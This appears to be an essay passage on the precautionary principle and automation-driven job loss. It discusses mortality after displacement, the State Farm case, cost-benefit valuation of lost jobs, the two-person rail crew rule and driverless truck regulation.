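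Sachs (2011) argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that putting the burden of proof on firms makes them research the risks their products pose to health and the environment. This is a good argument for requiring toxicity tests, because a chemical company is well placed to pay for tests on its own solvent. The argument is much weaker for employment, because a freight company has no special knowledge of what shoppers will buy when goods become cheaper.

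Another reply is to apply the precautionary principle only to catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports precautions against such worst cases. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters, and politicians may delay when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future. Sunstein also relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty.

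*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) discusses a similar principle that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based on the work of John Rawls. Gardiner would have governments choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, but only when three conditions hold: they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in disaster. These conditions avoid much of Sunstein's objection, because they stop governments from using the principle against every small risk.

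### Knowing which way the harm runs

Suppose scientists suspect that a solvent causes cancer. Their estimates range from 0 to 200 deaths a year, but none of them expects the solvent to prevent cancer. A ban would therefore save between 0 and 200 lives a year, provided that manufacturers don't replace the solvent with something worse. The scientists are uncertain about how much good the ban would do, whereas economists can't rule out that a ban on driverless trucks would reduce employment.

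Medicines are a hard case for this contrast because their net effect can be as unclear as that of the trucks. Suppose that among 10,000 patients a drug prevents 40 fatal heart attacks and causes between 10 and 70 fatal bleeds. On balance, it could save up to 30 lives or cause up to 30 deaths. Regulators still keep such a drug off the market while they test it, because they can count both kinds of death in a trial of similar patients. Precaution can therefore make sense even when no one yet knows whether a product does more good than harm, as long as someone can find out before its release.

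The contrast also applies only to total employment. Long-haul drivers stand to lose work whether total employment rises or falls, so a precaution for them, such as preparing income support before driverless trucks arrive, can't end up protecting the wrong people, whereas a ban might.

### When the restriction causes the same kind of harm

A ban on a solvent mainly costs its makers and users money. The European Commission gives more weight to public health than to economic considerations, so it can accept a substantial financial cost for an uncertain gain in health. That priority doesn't help a legislator decide whether to protect a driver's job at the expense of a warehouse worker's.

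Restrictions can affect employment before they take effect. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulation and Jobs* (2021) reports that regulation seems to have little effect on the total number of American jobs, but that uncertainty about future regulation temporarily reduces hiring. Recruiting and training are expensive to reverse, so firms wait to hire until they know the rules. After a sudden rise in this uncertainty, total employment falls by an estimated 0.16 percent at most, and employment among adults without a high school diploma by 0.46 percent.

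These effects are small and mostly brief, and the Center's measure covers regulation in general, so the estimate can't predict the effect of a rule about trucks. But a legislature that spent years threatening to restrict the trucks could discourage employers from hiring the less educated workers it was trying to protect.

Safety restrictions can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. If a government blocks a nuclear power station, the electricity company may burn more coal, and the smoke may kill people. If driverless trucks crash less often than trucks with human drivers, banning them leads to more deaths. So this difference between safety and employment is one of degree. A safety regulator can at least compare crashes per mile with and without drivers, but nobody can directly count the warehouse jobs that would have existed.

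### Deaths after job loss

Money can replace a lost wage, but it can't restore a life. If displaced workers lost only income, a government could allow an innovation, see who was worse off and pay them, but some displaced workers die earlier than they otherwise would have.

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s with death records up to 2006. Men who had been with their employer for a long time died at rates 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. The effect declined sharply, but after twenty years their annual risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If an increase of that size lasted indefinitely, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

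Suppose 3 in every 1,000 men of that age normally die each year. If 10,000 of them lose their jobs, a 50 to 100 percent increase in that rate means 15 to 30 additional deaths in the first year. In total, the group would lose 10,000 to 15,000 years of life expectancy.

Sullivan and von Wachter conclude that their results are not due to unhealthy workplaces or to employers dismissing less healthy workers first, which would exaggerate the effect. Using Dutch records, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* finds that older men who lost their jobs when a firm closed were 0.60 percentage points more likely to die within five years, or 60 additional deaths per 10,000 men. Both studies concern men with long or stable careers, so the effect may be quite different for a 25-year-old who has held three jobs.

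Deaths caused by job loss depend on how many people lose their jobs, not on the net change in employment. If driverless trucks displace 10,000 drivers and create 10,000 warehouse jobs, some of the drivers may still die early. A legislator can therefore expect some harm to health without knowing whether total employment will rise or fall.

Payments might prevent part of that harm. Sullivan and von Wachter found that mortality rose more among workers who lost more earnings, so replacing those earnings could save lives, though they did not test this. The Dutch study points to stress and lifestyle changes, which a payment may only partly prevent. Help finding a new job quickly could matter as much as the money.

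The deaths do not by themselves justify a ban, because driverless trucks may also save lives by preventing crashes. If each person killed in a crash would have lived another 40 years, a loss of 10,000 to 15,000 years of life equals 250 to 375 crash deaths. Trucks that displaced 10,000 drivers but prevented 50 crash deaths a year would offset that loss in 5 to 7.5 years. A legislature could allow the trucks for their safety benefit and spend more on helping the displaced drivers.

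### Could mass unemployment be a catastrophe?

A patient's death or a species' extinction is permanent, whereas total employment usually recovers. American unemployment fell from nearly 15 percent in April 2020 to below 4 percent by the end of 2021. That recovery was possible because many closed businesses reopened and needed workers again. If AI could do the work more cheaply, the jobs might never return, and even if the economy eventually created other jobs, the people who had lost theirs would not get their careers back.

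Permanent mass unemployment might therefore count as a catastrophe. Two of Gardiner's conditions could well hold, because economists have no agreed probability for it and people without income could suffer terribly. The condition that governments care little about the possible gains is much harder to meet. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, unemployment is high, but the economy is almost a third larger than it would be without AI. Those gains could pay for medical care or an income guarantee, and patients who need a new treatment would not regard present medicine as good enough.

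The case for holding AI back also weakens as a government gets better at supporting people without work. The loss of jobs could be a disaster if the government has no way to tax the owners of AI or to pay everyone else, but perhaps not if everyone would still have a decent income, though it would still be serious. Building a system for making these payments is itself a precaution, and it doesn't require the government to give up the technology.

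This argument concerns technologies that could replace people across much of the economy. Even the Teamsters' figure of 400,000 threatened jobs is only about 2 percent of California's workforce. The decades of delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model also depend on far more harm than driverless trucks alone could do. Sunstein's warning about politicians who postpone spending still applies, because a legislature might put off preparing for mass unemployment until it was too late.

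### What firms can prove before release

A chemical company can test a solvent on animals, and a truck maker can measure stopping distances on a wet track. But a trial on a few freight routes can't measure the trucks' effect on total employment, so if a legislature required proof of that effect before release, no company could provide it.

Safety testing also misses some harms. If a drug kills one patient in 50,000, a trial with 5,000 patients has about a 10 percent chance of including such a death. Some harms take longer to appear than any trial lasts, and the European Commission mentions effects that surface only after ten or twenty years. Regulators therefore keep monitoring a medicine after they approve it. They can also withdraw it quickly, whereas a company that has dismissed its drivers may be unable to rehire them.

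Monitoring employment effects after release works better than requiring proof of them in advance. The Commission says precautionary measures should make clear who must produce the missing evidence. A freight company can't show how its trucks will affect employment nationwide, but it can report its own hours, layoffs and hiring. A state agency could then combine the figures from many companies and regions.

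### What an uncertain agency has to explain

An American agency that restricts a technology, or lifts a restriction, must be able to defend its reasons in court. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision of 1983. A federal safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action on their part. Manufacturers then planned to install automatic belts that people could easily detach. The agency cancelled the requirement because it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points.

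The Court agreed that serious uncertainty can be a good reason to cancel a rule, or not to issue one. But it held that an agency can't "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'" to justify its decision. The agency has to discuss the evidence it has and explain how the facts connect to its choice.

The agency had not done so. Surveys of drivers whose cars already had automatic belts showed that belt use had more than doubled. The agency could reasonably doubt that other drivers would behave the same way, because many of those cars would not start until the belts were fastened and their buyers were not typical. But it had overlooked that forgetful drivers have to remember to put on an ordinary belt, while they would have to make an effort to detach an automatic one. It also had not considered requiring airbags alone, although it still believed they worked.

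An agency with authority over driverless trucks could therefore lose in court, whether it allowed or blocked them, if its only explanation was that nobody knows what they will do to jobs. But the requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds. *Thin Rationality Review* argues that the requirement is much weaker than its wording suggests, and compares insisting on facts nobody has yet to funding only research whose results people already know. An agency can explain why it has to decide now and why one mistake would be worse than the other.

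Legal authority may be a bigger obstacle for an agency than explaining its reasons. Bolinder (2026) argues that before judges consider those reasons, they must decide whether Congress gave the agency the power to act. If a statute lets an agency regulate trucks only for safety, the agency can't restrict them to preserve jobs, however well it explains the economics. A legislature can tax driverless miles without giving a court the kind of explanation that *State Farm* requires of agencies.

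### Putting a price on lost jobs

American agencies generally compare the costs and benefits of a major rule before they issue it. In *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012), the legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner criticise agencies for leaving job losses out of the comparison. An agency may estimate how many jobs a rule would eliminate and weaken the rule if the number seems too high, but it doesn't state a threshold. Masur and Posner would put a money value on what displaced workers lose and include it among the costs.

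Suppose a pollution rule costs firms $50 million and brings health benefits worth $80 million, for a net gain of $30 million. If it also displaces 400 workers who lose $100,000 each, the extra $40 million cost turns that gain into a $10 million loss. For a rule that slows automation, officials would count the losses it prevents as a benefit and subtract the losses it causes, including those of people who would have found work if freight had become cheaper. Officials using this method have to state their estimates, but they would still be uncertain about jobs elsewhere.

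A preserved job's worth to the country depends on what the worker would otherwise do, so the full wage is the wrong measure. Suppose a rule keeps a second person on a train at a cost of $120,000 a year, and without the rule that person would eventually do work worth $80,000 a year elsewhere. Keeping the job sacrifices little output while the person would have been unemployed, but $80,000 a year once they would have found other work. If the rule's only purpose is to protect that worker, it should expire, because its benefit fades while its cost continues. If the second person prevents accidents, the benefit lasts as long as the risk does.

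### Two people on every train

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, issued a rule that generally requires at least two. Railroads sued, and in August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all of their arguments in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, including the argument that the agency had failed to consider substantial labour costs. The vote was 2–1, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*.

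The agency's interest in crew size grew after a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not determine whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident. The agency proposed a two-person rule in 2016, then withdrew it in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. Another court struck down the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had not dealt with the safety concerns that many people had raised.

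When the agency returned to the issue, it still had no accident data showing that one-person crews were more dangerous. It pointed out instead that some trains had grown to nearly three miles long, and that a second person can set hand brakes, catch mistakes and take charge if the engineer falls ill. It also cited research on crews' work and first-hand accounts of accidents that two people had avoided together. The Eleventh Circuit held that this evidence was enough, because agencies may act without "gold-standard quantitative data."

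Some of this evidence is weak. The agency pointed out that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. Most trains already had at least two people on board, so the increase can't show that a second person prevents such accidents. The argument about illness is better, since a lone engineer who falls ill has nobody on board to take over.

The rule also preserves jobs, and rail unions have defended it strongly. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* contends that the agency acted "under the guise of safety" after Congress had refused to set a minimum crew size. The group filed a brief supporting the railroads. Unions benefit from the rule and railroads would save on wages without it, but neither fact shows whether one person is enough to run a train safely.

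The rule's exceptions are better evidence of its purpose. Small railroads may keep one-person operations they had already run for at least two years, and they may start new ones without special approval if the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads have to submit a risk assessment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. If the rule were meant only to preserve jobs, there would be no reason to let a railroad remove the second person after showing this. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, now wants permanent protection for both the engineer and the conductor. That protection would be harder to justify on safety grounds alone if it had no such exception.

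### Drivers in driverless trucks and English tests for train crews

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving vehicles, but the governor vetoed both. The state's April 2026 rules, which the Teamsters are challenging in court, allow driverless trucks.

A person on board the truck could help if the software failed in a way it could not handle alone. But people pay less attention when they have nothing to do. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the operator was looking at a phone. The case for requiring an operator therefore depends on how often people take over in time, which companies could measure in trials. If the truck can reliably detect a fault and stop by itself, there is little safety reason to require an operator.

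An operator requirement would preserve more driving jobs than a modest tax on driverless miles, because companies could pay the tax and still remove the driver. The requirement would also prevent most of the fall in freight rates that might create jobs elsewhere. If its purpose is safety, the legislature could let companies remove the operator once they prove that their trucks are at least as safe without one. A legislature that wants to protect jobs would have to openly defend giving up cheaper freight, and could compare that loss with the cost of paying displaced drivers directly.

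Federal officials gave both safety and jobs as reasons for a rule they proposed on 31 July 2026. *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews crossing into the US* (Funk, 2026) reports that the administration wants to make sure that the crews understand safety information in English and that railroads' use of them doesn't threaten American jobs. Two major rail unions praised the proposal. Inspectors at two Texas rail yards had found several instances of crews having trouble with English, which they may need to explain a hazardous cargo to firefighters.

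That evidence supports a language test, but it provides little information about American jobs. Mexican crews who pass the test can still bring trains across the border. An existing rule stops them from operating more than 10 miles inside the United States, however good their English is, so the limit needs a separate justification.
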